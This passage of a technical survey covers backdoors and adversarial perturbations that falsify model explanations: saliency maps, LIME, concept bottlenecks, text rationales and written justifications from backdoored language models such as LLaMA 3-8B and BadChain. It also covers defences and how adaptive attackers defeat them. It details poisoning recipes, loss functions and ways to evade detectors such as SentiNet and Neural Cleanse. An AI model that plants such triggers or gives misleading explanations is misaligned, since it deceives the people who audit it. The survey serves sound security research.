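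The patch covered 8.2% of the picture. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, an ordinary adversarial patch produced the chosen class in almost every case and accounted for 76.3% of the map's total brightness. The disguised patch accounted for 6.8%, less than a uniform map would place there, but it produced the chosen class in only 77.9% of cases. The disguise partly carried over to an occlusion method on another network, where the patch's share fell from 80.4% to 31.6%, still almost four times its share of the area.

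Subramanya and colleagues also optimised single patches over many training pictures and tested them on new ones. They made 20 patches, one for each class of a smaller dataset. Seventeen succeeded on more than 90% of the pictures, while the worst, for "cow", succeeded on 34.3%. None accounted for more than 3.7% of the explanation map. Such a patch works much like a backdoor trigger, because the attacker can prepare it once and apply it to any picture, but the attacker does not tamper with the model. The patch also covers about five times as much of the picture as the trigger in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

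The table compares the usual form of the joint attack, a perturbation calculated for one input, with an explanation-aware backdoor.

| | Perturbation of one input | Explanation-aware backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Knowledge of the model's parameters and the explanation method; control over the input's exact pixel values | Control of the training process, or the means to replace the model; a guess at the explanation method |
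| Work per input | Hundreds of optimisation steps | Adding a fixed pattern |
| Reach | One picture on one model | Any picture that carries the trigger |
| Choice of class and false map | Free for each input | Fixed during training |
| What a defender could inspect | The input, for instance by smoothing it and comparing predictions; the model is clean | The model and where it came from; inputs, for a recurring pattern |

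Which method is practical depends largely on the attacker's access. A perturbation relies on exact pixel values, so it suits an attacker who submits image files and has a copy of the model. A backdoor or a visible patch works better for an attacker who uses a printed sticker seen through a camera.

### A trigger for the map and a perturbation for the class

Noppel and colleagues combined a backdoor with an adversarial perturbation in a small experiment in 2023. The backdoor in their CIFAR-10 classifier preserved its predictions but made Grad-CAM show a bright square when the trigger was present. They then used an ordinary adversarial perturbation, calculated in seven steps with a limit of 8/255, to make the classifier mistake dogs for cats.

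Without the trigger, the perturbation succeeded on 70.3% of the dogs. When the researchers stamped the trigger onto the finished adversarial example, the rate fell to 65.7%, presumably because the square covered some of the perturbed pixels. When they instead calculated the perturbation with the trigger already in place and left the trigger's pixels unchanged, the rate rose to 68.3% and the false map improved. All three rates are low compared with the 100% that Zhang and colleagues report for ordinary adversarial examples, but their attack could take up to 1,000 steps.

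Noppel and colleagues did not pursue the idea, since an attacker who can plant a backdoor for the explanation can also plant one for the prediction. They show example maps but give no average distances. The combination would still have one advantage over a dual backdoor, which fixes the target class during training. With a perturbation, the attacker could choose the target class for each picture, such as cat or ship for a picture of a dog.

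### The composite attack

Noppel's thesis reverses these roles. In its composite attack, an ordinary backdoor controls the prediction, and a perturbation calculated for each picture repairs the explanation. Training the backdoor therefore does not involve explanations, and poisoning the data is enough to plant it, whereas the attempt to plant an explanation-aware backdoor through data alone was unstable.

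The attacker copies 1% of the training pictures, adds the black-bordered square to the copies and labels them with the attacker's class. The victim then trains a ResNet20 on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data in the normal way. Once the model is in use, the attacker stamps the trigger on a picture and calculates a perturbation δ for the remaining pixels. With x̃ = (x ⊕ T) + δ, the objective is

(1 − λ) · CE(x̃, t; θ̃) + λ · MSE(h(x̃; θ̃), r)

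The perturbation is zero on the trigger and at most 8/255 elsewhere. The attack runs for 500 steps, optimises only the explanation for the first 100, and uses Softplus in place of ReLU throughout the optimisation. The target map r can be different for every picture.

Noppel tested four targets: the bright square, a bright patch in the corner opposite the trigger, a clean model's map of the clean picture, and its map of some other picture. He trained three clean and three poisoned models and averaged the results. The table shows the success rate followed by the distance to the target map. An explanation-aware backdoor cannot target a different arbitrary map for each picture, so the cells for that case are empty.

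| Explanation method and target | Trigger only | Joint attack on a clean model | Explanation-aware backdoor | Composite attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, square | 99.6%; 0.291 | 67.8%; 0.174 | 89.6%; 0.182 | 100%; 0.112 |
| Gradients, opposite corner | 99.6%; 0.026 | 63.6%; 0.008 | 99.8%; 0.017 | 100%; 0.010 |
| Gradients, clean picture's map | 99.6%; 0.028 | 48.5%; 0.015 | 99.9%; 0.023 | 100%; 0.006 |
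| Gradients, other picture's map | 99.6%; 0.026 | 54.4%; 0.016 | – | 100%; 0.007 |
| Grad-CAM, square | 99.6%; 0.283 | 95.3%; 0.079 | 100%; 0.047 | 100%; 0.073 |
| Grad-CAM, opposite corner | 99.6%; 0.148 | 99.8%; 0.014 | 100%; 0.004 | 100%; 0.025 |
| Grad-CAM, clean picture's map | 99.6%; 0.124 | 31.0%; 0.005 | 100%; 0.015 | 100%; 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM, other picture's map | 99.6%; 0.127 | 53.3%; 0.011 | – | 100%; 0.001 |

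These numbers are on different scales from the earlier backdoor results. Pictures already in the attacker's class count as successes here, so even a clean model scores 10%. The distances are also smaller overall, and the "trigger only" column gives each target's distance from an undisguised map.

The composite attack always produced the attacker's class. For plain gradients, its maps were closer to the target than the explanation-aware backdoor's in every comparison. For Grad-CAM, the backdoor came closer when the target was one of the two artificial shapes, and the composite attack came closer when the target was the clean picture's map, which is the case that matters most for photographs. A small perturbation can probably reach a natural map more easily than an artificial shape because the network already produces natural maps.

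The joint attack did far worse here than in the 2018 experiments, with a success rate as low as 31%. A CIFAR-10 picture has only about a fiftieth as many values to perturb as an ImageNet picture, so the attacker has less room. The procedure may also have lowered the success rate, because all of Noppel's perturbations begin with steps that target only the explanation, while Zhang and colleagues begin with the prediction. Starting with the explanation suits the composite attack, in which the trigger already controls the prediction, but it may understate what a joint attack can do on small pictures.

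### How well the perturbation hides the trigger

Noppel tested whether the map still reveals the trigger by measuring how much of the trigger lies in the part of the map above a brightness threshold. He used the models whose target was the opposite corner. With Grad-CAM and no disguise, the map covered all of the trigger at thresholds of 10% and 30%, and 95% of it at 50%. The composite attack reduced these shares to 39%, 15% and 5%, and the explanation-aware backdoor reduced them to zero.

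SentiNet's usual threshold of 15% lies in the range where the composite attack still leaves part of the trigger visible. That part may not activate the backdoor when SentiNet pastes it onto other pictures, but Noppel did not run SentiNet on this attack. Plain gradient maps would have been a poor trigger detector even without a disguise, because they covered only 25% of the trigger at the lowest threshold and 2% at a threshold of 50%.

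Some of the trigger may remain visible in the explanation map because the attacker cannot perturb the trigger. Noppel tested this on clean models by leaving one quarter of each picture unperturbed and using the square map as the target. For Grad-CAM, the error was 0.137 in the unperturbed quarter and between 0.099 and 0.105 in the others. For gradients, it was 0.199 in the unperturbed quarter and about 0.13 in the others. The map is therefore hardest to forge where the attacker most needs to change it, though the trigger is much smaller than a quarter of the picture.

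Noppel also tested whether a finished picture would work on the other two poisoned models, which had the same architecture and the same kind of backdoor. The trigger still worked, with success rates of at least 99.8%, but the disguise did not. When the target was the clean picture's Grad-CAM map, the distance from it rose from 0.001 to 0.107, close to the 0.124 of an undisguised trigger. The thesis describes the distances as decreasing, but its own figures show that they rose. Noppel did not test transfer between explanation methods, but the 2018 results suggest that a perturbation aimed at Grad-CAM would rarely fool a different method.

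### What the composite attacker must be able to do

Unlike an explanation-aware backdoor, the composite attack does not require control of the training process. The attacker only has to add images to the training data, and can wait until the model is in use to guess the explanation method and choose a false map. The attack can also work without the disguise. If a filter removes the perturbation but leaves the trigger, the attack still works as an ordinary backdoor, whereas a pure joint attack would lose its effect on both the explanation and the prediction.

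In return, the attacker needs the exact parameters of the finished model, because the disguise does not work even on a near-identical one. Someone who had no part in the training would find it hard to both plant poisoned pictures and obtain the finished model, but could do so if the developer trains on pictures collected from the web and then publishes the model. The attacker must also run an optimisation for every picture and control its pixels digitally. To imitate a clean picture's map, the attacker needs a clean model as a reference. Noppel therefore calls the assumptions behind the two attacks incomparable.

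The composite attack also gives a defender more to inspect. The poisoned pictures carry a visible square and a wrong label, so an examination of the training data might reveal them. The model isn't trained to keep its maps normal, so it contains an ordinary backdoor, the kind that NeuronInspect is designed to detect. The perturbation arrives only with the attacked picture, so it cannot affect an inspection before deployment.

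## Attacks on black-box explanations, concepts and written rationales

An attacker can train a backdoor that controls a saliency map by differentiating the map with respect to the model's parameters, as Noppel and colleagues did for gradients, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation. Many explanations are produced in other ways. LIME only queries the model, some models predict from named concepts or a selected passage of text, and language models can explain their answers in prose. Researchers have planted backdoors in models with each of these kinds of explanation, but only some of the backdoors are designed to control the explanation.

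### LIME and the gap between scores and labels

The weights w of the linear model that LIME fits to its greyed-out variants of a picture are, in the basic form of the method, a weighted least-squares solution:

w = (ZᵀΠZ)⁻¹ ZᵀΠ p

Each row of Z describes one variant of the picture, with a 1 for every visible segment and a 0 for every grey one, plus a constant 1 for the intercept. Π gives more weight to variants close to the original, and p lists the model's probabilities for the predicted class. LIME is a black-box method for its user, but an attacker who controls the model can shape the outputs in p, and w is a linear function of p.

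*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) presents Makrut, a set of attacks on LIME that manipulate the model. One makes the explanations uninformative for every input, and another hides the features that an unfair model relies on. Neither needs a trigger. The third is a backdoor that produces a specific explanation when a trigger pattern is present.

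All three exploit the difference between soft labels, which are the model's probabilities, and hard labels, which are the classes it predicts. LIME uses the probabilities, while users mostly act on the predicted class. A constructed example, which is not from the paper, shows how much the probabilities can change while the predicted class stays the same. A classifier with ten classes is given a picture with two segments, a dog and some grass.

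| Visible segments | Normal model, probability of "dog" | Manipulated model, probability of "dog" | Predicted class in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and grass | 0.90 | 0.90 | Dog |
| Dog only | 0.90 | 0.20 | Dog |
| Grass only | 0.05 | 0.45 | Cat |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | Cat |

"Dog" can win with a probability of 0.20 if the other nine classes share the remaining 0.80 equally, and lose with 0.45 if "cat" has 0.50. If all four variants count equally, LIME gives the dog a weight of 0.85 and the grass 0 in the normal model. In the manipulated model, the dog gets 0.30 and the grass 0.55, although both models predict the same class for every variant. With only two classes, the attacker could not give the grass the larger weight without changing a prediction, because "dog" would need a probability above 0.5 to win.

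A trigger makes the attack harder, because LIME also greys out the segment that contains it. Suppose the model gives the manipulated probabilities only when a third segment contains a trigger. The model then behaves normally on the half of all possible variants that lack the trigger. The dog's weight rises to about 0.58 and the grass's falls to about 0.28, so the false explanation fails. The attacker would have to exaggerate the manipulated probabilities, or use a trigger that covers the whole picture and survives partial greying.

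An older attack on LIME uses the greyed-out variants as the signal that the model is being explained. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that many of these queries do not resemble real data. SHAP also estimates each feature's contribution from altered inputs. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes the attack as using a separate random forest classifier, which learns to tell LIME's queries from real records. The full model applies a discriminatory rule to real records and a harmless rule to the queries, so LIME describes the harmless rule. The attack has no trigger, so it affects every explanation without anyone adding anything to the input.

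Hegde and colleagues warn against relying on black-box explanations even when a user can verify that the answers come from the model in question. This check would catch an operator who sends LIME's queries to a different, more presentable model, but it would miss a model whose own probabilities mislead LIME.

### Concepts that carry the trigger

Noppel traces the weakness of feature attributions to the fact that they only approximate a highly non-linear model. A concept bottleneck model avoids the approximation by making the explanation part of the computation. One part of the network, g, turns the picture x into a list of concepts, such as "beak length: short" or "wing colour: white", and another part, f, predicts the class from this list alone:

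ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The user sees the concepts ĉ. Since f has no other information, they really are the basis of the prediction, whatever the picture shows.

*Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents two backdoors for such models, CAT and CAT+. The trigger is a fixed set of values for some of the concepts. The attacker writes these values into the concept annotations of some training examples from outside the target class and relabels those examples as the target class, leaving the images unchanged. This requires access to the training data but not to the training process. Crowd workers often supply concept annotations, so an attacker could plausibly gain this access.

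CAT chooses the concepts that matter least for the target class, according to the coefficients of a simple classifier trained on the annotations. It sets all of them to whichever value, 0 or 1, is rarer in the dataset. CAT+ chooses one concept and value at a time, each time taking the pair with the highest score

Z = p(p − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₀))

where p₀ is the target class's share of the training data and p is its probability given that concept value. CAT+ therefore prefers values that already go with the target class, which is nearly the opposite of CAT's approach.

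The trigger consisted of 20 of the model's 116 concepts for photographs of 200 bird species, and 17 of 85 concepts for a set of animal photographs. The table compares CAT and CAT+ with a trigger made of randomly chosen concepts.

| Dataset and share of poisoned examples | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy with CAT / CAT+ | Attack success, random concepts | Attack success, CAT / CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
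| Birds, 2% | 80.7% | 80.4% / 80.3% | 0.4% | 24.4% / 77.7% |
| Birds, 10% | 80.7% | 75.0% / 75.5% | 5.8% | 59.3% / 93.0% |
| Animals, 2% | 84.7% | 83.0% / 82.9% | 1.6% | 31.4% / 25.3% |
| Animals, 10% | 84.7% | 76.1% / 77.0% | 9.0% | 64.8% / 65.3% |

CAT+ is much stronger than CAT on the birds but not on the other animals. Lai and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of concepts in each dataset, and suggest that more detailed explanations may give an attacker more opportunities. Two datasets are weak evidence for this, and they cite 312 bird concepts although their model uses only 116.

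The researchers measured these success rates by writing the trigger values directly into the concept list, between g and f. A real attacker can only submit a picture, so the rates show how f reacts to the pattern but not how easily an attacker could produce it. The rates also lack a useful baseline. CAT+ selects values that are associated with the target class, so an unpoisoned model might also choose that class if someone wrote 20 such values into its concept list.

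Lai and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on the birds. They trained a second network to alter each picture slightly so that g would output the trigger concepts. The altered pictures were very similar to the originals (SSIM 0.92), and the model assigned 53.3% of them to the target class. Training this network requires the finished model, as the composite attack does, and the alteration differs for each picture, so it is closer to an adversarial perturbation than to a sticker. Measuring what the backdoor adds would require training the same kind of network against an unpoisoned model.

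Lai and colleagues say their attack forces the model to "lie" about its reasoning, for instance by activating the concept "tree" to justify the prediction "wolf". In an earlier version of the paper, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) denied that CAT falsifies anything on the concept layer. Both descriptions are partly right. The displayed concepts are a false description of the animal, since the picture may show none of them, but they are an accurate account of the model's decision, because f computed the class from exactly those values. They also show the reader the trigger in plain words.

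The disguise therefore works only if nobody notices 20 unusual entries in a list of 116. Lai and colleagues asked three computer-vision experts to pick out the triggered examples from the concept lists of 30 triggered and 30 clean ones. The experts' F1 scores were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. Calling every example triggered would have scored 0.667, almost as high as the best expert. The lowest score corresponds to flagging three examples and being right about one. GPT-4 with vision scored between 0.605 and 0.652.

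Neural Cleanse, which looks for pixel triggers, flagged two wrong bird species and missed the real target, as expected, because training never linked the target class to a pixel pattern. Some concept models let the user correct individual concepts, and correcting the false ones would also remove the trigger.

*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) presents a related attack on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The attack uses CLIP's internal representation of a concept as the trigger, instead of adding a pattern to the input. The concept only activates the backdoor and does not serve as an explanation.

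### A selector that filters out the trigger

Rationalization models apply a similar idea to text. A selector, called the generator in this literature, picks words or sentences from the input, and a predictor classifies the text from this selection alone. The model shows the user this selection, called the rationale, as its explanation. For example, if a review complains that a film has no logic and no tone, the selector might highlight the complaint about logic, and the predictor would classify the review as negative.

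In *Backdooring Rationalization*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary backdoors work poorly on these models. If the selector leaves the trigger out of the rationale, the predictor never receives it. Training encourages this omission by rewarding the selector for short, continuous passages that resemble sensible evidence.

Their own attack, BadRNL, treats the selector as a second target. It starts with a search for effective triggers, using the gradients of a clean model to find words or a sentence that raise the classification error while keeping the rationale close to a chosen one. The attacker then inserts the trigger directly before the first passage that human annotators marked as evidence, changes the label, and marks the trigger as evidence too. With x for the text, z for the annotated rationale and y for the label, training minimises

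Σ_clean [ L_RAT(G(x), z) + L_CLS(P(z), y) ] + α · Σ_poisoned [ L_RAT(G(x), z) + L_CLS(P(z), y) ]

L_RAT penalises the selector G for departing from the annotated rationale, and L_CLS penalises the predictor P for a wrong label. The weight α sets the influence of the poisoned texts, whose rationales include the trigger. The selector learns to pass the trigger to the predictor, which learns to predict the label linked to it. Kong and colleagues also train on the poisoned texts first, since a single fixed link between trigger and label is easier to learn than the normal task.

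They tested the attack on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives the share of triggered texts that models with and without a backdoor assigned to the attacker's class.

| Dataset and type of trigger | No backdoor | Ordinary backdoor (BadNets) | BadRNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, words | 7.6% | 47.1% | 100% |
| FEVER, sentence | 26.9% | 51.4% | 100% |
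| MultiRC, words | 64.2% | 84.0% | 100% |
| MultiRC, sentence | 75.0% | 87.9% | 100% |

The evidence that selectors resist ordinary backdoors is clearest on FEVER. On MultiRC, the trigger texts sway even a clean model, so neither the 84% nor the 100% measures the backdoor's effect alone. BadRNL reduced accuracy on ordinary texts only slightly. With the word trigger, accuracy was 68.8% on FEVER, against 69.3% for the clean model, and 57.9% on MultiRC, against 59.5%.

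The effect of trigger position supports the explanation that the selector acts as a filter. On FEVER, a trigger sentence always worked next to the genuine evidence, but worked in only 48.0% of cases at the end of the text. The selector tends to select continuous passages, so it is more likely to include words beside real evidence. In practice, the attacker would have to guess where that evidence is. Word triggers were less sensitive to position, working in 87.7% of cases at the beginning of the text and 88.6% at the end.

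In Kong and colleagues' tests, the rationale loss improved the quality of the rationales only modestly. On FEVER with sentence triggers, agreement with human annotators rose from 41.8% to 43.1%. They take such scores as a sign that BadRNL's rationales stay faithful under attack, but the scores come from ordinary texts. On triggered texts, the model is trained to include the trigger in the rationale. In their illustration, the highlighted passage includes the meaningless phrase "season doubling !". This rationale is faithful because the predictor did rely on the phrase, and a careful reader would have a good chance of spotting the problem. An explanation-preserving backdoor is instead designed to keep the trigger out of the explanation.

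An attacker can also change the rationale without changing the answer. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes word sequences that do this when inserted into any text in a dataset. The attacker calculates them from a trained model's parameters, so the method resembles the universal image patches and involves no backdoor. The new rationale is still the text the predictor receives as input.

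### Language models that explain a triggered answer

A language model can state its answer first and then write a justification, which need not mention what caused the answer. Written explanations are therefore more like post-hoc saliency maps than like concept lists, which are tied to the answer.

Ge, Li and colleagues (*When Backdoors Speak*, 2024) examined what backdoored models write in this situation. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA 3-8B on 500 ordinary film reviews and 50 poisoned ones that ended with the word "random". The poisoned examples altered only the sentiment label and contained no explanations. They then had the model complete the sentence "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because", or the same sentence with "negative". They collected five explanations for each of 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs, and GPT-4o rated the explanations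 from 1 to 5.

The explanations became much worse when the trigger was present. Average relevance fell from 4.48 to 2.01 and coherence from 4.06 to 1.90. The five explanations of a triggered review also agreed less with one another. In about 17% of the triggered cases, the model named the trigger as the reason, for example by calling the meaningless token "##" a positive word. Other explanations were more persuasive. For a review that called a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate", the model's explanation was that the words were negative but the film sounded impactful and thought-provoking.

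Ge and colleagues also found that when the model explained a triggered answer, it attended less to the review and more to the words it had just written. Given five examples, GPT-4o distinguished explanations of clean inputs from those of triggered inputs with 97.5% accuracy. A simple classifier that used the model's internal word probabilities instead of the explanation's text reached 98.8%.

These results may reflect wrong answers as much as backdoors. The prompt states the verdict and asks for reasons, and the verdict is usually wrong when the trigger is present. A model without a backdoor would also struggle to explain why a negative review is positive. If its explanations were just as poor, the detector would be picking up wrong verdicts, which is useful but would not identify a trigger.

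In these models the explanation changes as a side effect, whereas *BadChain* (2024) plants part of the written reasoning on purpose. It puts manipulated worked examples into the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. When a question contains the phrase "in arcane parlance", GPT-4 adds a step that multiplies the result by 2.1. The attack depends on this step because it connects the normal calculation to the wrong answer. Anyone who reads the reasoning can see the extra step, so the reasoning is corrupted but does not conceal the corruption.

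### Which attacks control the explanation

The table shows separately whether the attacker chose what the explanation would contain and whether the explanation hides the real basis of the answer. The word "deception" tends to blur this distinction.

| Attack | Did the attacker choose the content of the explanation? | Does it hide what caused the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger against LIME (Hegde and colleagues) | Yes | It can, since the attacker chooses the explanation |
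| CAT and CAT+ (Lai and colleagues) | Only the concept values that form the trigger | No, the false concepts are the cause |
| BadRNL (Kong and colleagues) | Yes, the selector learns to include the trigger | No, the trigger is in the rationale |
| *BadChain* | Yes, one planted step | No, the step is in the text |
| Backdoored LLaMA models (Ge and colleagues) | No | Often, but as a side effect |

Only the LIME attack is a full counterpart to the backdoors against saliency maps. It shows that the attacker does not need a differentiable map, as long as the explanation is computed separately from the decision. CAT, CAT+ and BadRNL are backdoors in explainable models, where the explanation remains tied to the decision and the attacker succeeds by corrupting the evidence for that decision.

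Written explanations lack that tie, so the poor quality that Ge and colleagues observed is weak protection. An attacker who controls the training data could add a fluent, innocent-sounding justification to every poisoned review, and training would then reward the model for producing both the justification and the false verdict. Ge and colleagues did not test a model trained this way.

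## Defences and attackers who adapt to them

SentiNet and Februus fail against an explanation-preserving backdoor because they locate the trigger with an explanation map that the attacker has trained the model to produce. Other defences examine the model, clean the input, compare several explanations or try to make explanations more stable. Most tests of these defences use an attacker who did not expect them. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and optimises the attack against it, is a harder test.

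### Searching the model for a backdoor

Fang and Choromanska tested their prediction-preserving attacks against four defences designed for ordinary backdoors. One of them, Neural Cleanse, looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign any picture to a given class. In a model with an ordinary backdoor, the attacker's class needs an unusually small change, because the trigger is a shortcut to it. Neural Cleanse missed all the models that Fang and Choromanska had trained to fool three explanation methods at once.

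A prediction-preserving attack keeps the correct labels on triggered pictures during training, so no class becomes easier to reach. A defence that looks for changed predictions therefore finds none, however much the trigger changes the explanation. Neural Cleanse also favours small changes, while the triggers were a photo filter and a moiré pattern, which cover the whole picture.

Dual and explanation-preserving backdoors change the prediction, which gives defenders more to find than prediction-preserving attacks do. They contain a shortcut to the attacker's class, and nothing in their training loss hides it. Noppel expects existing detection techniques to work against explanation-aware manipulations too, but he leaves the question open, especially for prediction-preserving attacks.

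Activation clustering examines the network's internal activations instead of its predictions. It relies on clean and triggered pictures forming two separate groups in the last hidden layer, even when the model gives them the same label. Fang and Choromanska took 320 pairs of pictures, one with the trigger and one without, reduced their activations to two dimensions and divided them into two clusters. They called the groups clearly separate if fewer than 5% of the pictures fell in the wrong cluster, and completely overlapping if more than 30% did.

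For most of the 24 attacked models, the method could hardly separate the two groups. The clearest separations all came from models attacked through Grad-CAM, either alone or together with the other methods. This is plausible because Grad-CAM builds its map from late activations, so an attacker who changes the map has to change those activations, whereas a gradient map can change while the activations stay almost the same.

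Activation clustering normally requires the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model does not have. A defender could instead cluster the activations from inputs collected while the model is in use. Noppel recommends re-examining a deployed model with suspicious inputs, since a dormant backdoor may become visible only after someone has triggered it. The clusters would be harder to find in practice than in the experiment, where half of the pictures contained the trigger.

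Fine-pruning tries to remove the backdoor without first detecting it. It deletes neurons that are barely active on clean pictures, because some of them may respond only to the trigger, and then fine-tunes the network on clean data. Fang and Choromanska found that their targeted attacks kept a high success rate as long as pruning left accuracy largely intact. Some non-targeted attacks became more successful.

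Pruning may fail because the false explanation does not depend on a few dedicated neurons. Noppel considers it unclear whether explanation-aware manipulations produce such neurons. Fang and Choromanska's pruning test was also unsuited to VisualBackProp, because they pruned the last hidden layer, which that method does not use.

### Removing the trigger from the input

The fourth defence was total variation denoising, which smooths a picture x by looking for a similar picture z with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels:

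minimise ½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ)² + μ Σ |zᵢ − zⱼ|, where the second sum runs over neighbouring pixels i and j

A larger μ smooths the picture more, which may remove a fine pattern such as moiré. The table shows the share of triggered X-rays on which the attack succeeded, before and after denoising.

| Explanation method attacked | Targeted attack | Non-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 83.7% → 17.5% | 88.0% → 53.8% |
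| Plain gradients | 75.0% → 19.6% | 63.1% → 27.1% |
| VisualBackProp | 94.0% → 15.7% | 99.2% → 73.7% |

Denoising stopped most of the targeted attacks and reduced the area under the ROC curve on clean X-rays by only 0.013 to 0.026, so Fang and Choromanska are too harsh in concluding that none of the four defences is effective. However, a failed attack does not guarantee a correct map, since the success rate only measures whether the map is close enough to what the attacker wanted.

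Denoising did almost nothing to stop the attack on the bird photographs. The targeted attack on Grad-CAM with VGG19 succeeded on 99.5% of the pictures both with and without denoising. The trigger, a photo filter, changes colours across large areas, and smoothing doesn't remove such changes. An attacker who expects denoising can therefore choose this kind of trigger without changing the training method.

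Noppel and colleagues tried to disrupt the trigger by adding random noise to the input of a model with a dual backdoor. Accuracy on clean pictures started to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the attack success rate did not fall until 2.5. Enough noise to stop the attack would therefore make the classifier useless. The trigger is probably robust because it always has the same shape and strong contrast, while the network has to recognise objects from details that noise easily hides.

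A defender can also rebuild the whole picture with a generative model, such as a diffusion model, which learns to restore pictures from noise. Unlike Februus, this approach does not need an explanation to find the trigger. Noppel expects such methods to work against explanation-aware attacks but does not present this as a test result. He warns that an attacker who knows the generative model can attack it as well.

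### Comparing several explanation methods

A defender can run several explanation methods on the same input and treat disagreement as a warning. This works only if a backdoor trained against one method does not also fool the others. Noppel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with backdoors whose target explanation was a bright square. The table shows the average squared error between the explanation map and the target square.

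| Backdoor trained against | Error on gradients | Error on Grad-CAM | Error on propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.120 | 1.517 | 1.613 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.315 | 0.043 | 0.350 |
| Propagation | 2.310 | 0.581 | 0.057 |
| All three | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The backdoor trained against gradients did not produce the square in Grad-CAM, where the error was 1.517, a correlation of only about 0.24. Comparing Grad-CAM with propagation offered much less protection, because both methods build on the same activation maps. The backdoor trained against Grad-CAM had an error of 0.350 on propagation, a correlation of about 0.83.

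A large error in this table means that the second method did not show the square, but the map could still be wrong. The experiment also does not show how a defender should recognise suspicious disagreement between methods. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps look different even for a model without a backdoor, so a defender would need to know how much they normally differ.

The last row shows the adaptive attacker's reply. The attacker replaces the single explanation term in the loss with a weighted sum:

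Σₕ wₕ · dsim(h(x; θ), r_x⁽ʰ⁾), with Σₕ wₕ = 1

Each explanation method h can have its own target map. With equal weights, all three kinds of map from the resulting model showed the square. Fang and Choromanska's attack on gradients, Grad-CAM and VisualBackProp together had already worked on larger images.

The last row probably overstates how well joint training works. Noppel and colleagues also report joint training separately for each type of attack, and the errors in the last row closely match those for the dual attack (0.030, 0.030 and 0.048), whereas the other rows are for prediction-preserving attacks. The separate results also seem to have the labels for gradients and propagation swapped, because the errors on clean pictures are far larger under "propagation" there but largest for gradients elsewhere. If so, the joint prediction-preserving attack had an error of 0.159 on gradients,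 slightly worse than the 0.120 for the backdoor trained against gradients alone.

Joint training still worked for the explanation-preserving attack, the one that matters most for hiding a trigger. The jointly trained model's error on Grad-CAM was 0.073, compared with 0.113 for a model trained against Grad-CAM alone. The accuracy figures for joint training are less reliable. They are all whole percentages, and the explanation-preserving models reach 95% and 96% on clean pictures, compared with 91.9% for the original model. This suggests that few pictures were tested.

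The attacker still has to guess which explanation methods the victim will use, and Noppel and colleagues think that training against all of them would probably take too much computation. But covering the few popular methods may be enough, and each additional white-box method mainly adds the computation needed to calculate and differentiate another map. The attacker can also learn which explanation method an automatic check such as SentiNet uses from its published description.

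Keeping the choice of explanation method secret would help most if the options included methods that work very differently from the popular ones. Occlusion and LIME need many queries for each input, so including them in training takes a lot of computation. Hegde and colleagues' attack on LIME shows that such methods are not safe from an attacker who prepares for them, but an attacker who prepared only for Grad-CAM would have less reason to expect success against them.

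### Averaging the explanation over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds noise to copies of an input and averages their gradient maps:

h_smooth(x; θ) = (1/n) Σₖ h(x + εₖ; θ)

The εₖ are samples of random noise. Averaging is meant to remove a false map that appears only at one exact input. Noppel and colleagues used 50 copies and a noise level of 20% of the input's range. With 50 copies, an explanation takes about 50 times as much computation.

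SmoothGrad did little against a dual backdoor trained on plain gradients, increasing the squared error by 0.112. The dual attack with the square target originally had an error of 0.031, so an increase of this size would still leave a correlation of about 0.93 with the false map.

Noppel and colleagues then included SmoothGrad in the attacker's training. The table compares the results with those of the original attacks on plain gradients, all trained with squared error.

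| Attack | Error with trigger, plain gradients | Error with trigger, SmoothGrad | Accuracy on clean pictures, plain gradients / SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | 0.120 | 0.011 | 91.7% / 89.7% |
| Dual | 0.031 | 0.011 | 91.7% / 90.0% |
| Explanation-preserving | 0.612 | 0.166 | 91.6% / 89.2% |

Both attacks that change the prediction had a success rate of 100%. Noppel and colleagues say that adaptive training restores the attack to its original effectiveness, but the maps came even closer to their targets than before. Averaging probably helps the attacker by removing the specks that make plain gradient maps hard to control. However, accuracy on clean pictures was about two percentage points lower.

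Replacing ReLU with Softplus also smooths explanations, and it takes less computation than averaging because it does not need 50 copies. Noppel prefers it to averaging as a protection against perturbed inputs. But it looks like a poor defence against these backdoors, because the attacker already uses Softplus during fine-tuning, and a victim who put it back would recreate the conditions under which the attacker trained the false maps.

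### Replacing the normalisation layers

Kadir and colleagues designed a defence specifically for explanation-aware backdoors. They had found that part of the planted behaviour was in the scales and shifts of batch normalisation. For an activation a in a given channel, batch normalisation computes

y = g · (a − m) / √(v + c) + b

The mean m and variance v are averages stored during training, g and b are the learned scale and shift, and c is a small constant. Whoever trained the model therefore determined m, v, g and b. Kadir and colleagues propose that the recipient replace these layers with channel-wise feature normalisation.

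If the new layers calculate the mean and variance from a channel's current activations and omit the learned scale and shift, they discard all four of the attacker's values. A unit whose shift made it switch on only for triggered pictures may then lose that behaviour. But normal classification also uses these values, so a defender would need to check how the replacement affects accuracy and the maps of clean pictures.

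In 2026, Noppel described this as the only work he knew of that aimed to remove explanation-aware manipulation from a model. He noted that it changes the model's architecture, and he left open whether it would work against an attacker who expected it. It may not, because such an attacker could freeze the scales and shifts during fine-tuning, or fine-tune the model with the replacement layers already in place.

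### Training the model to keep its explanations stable

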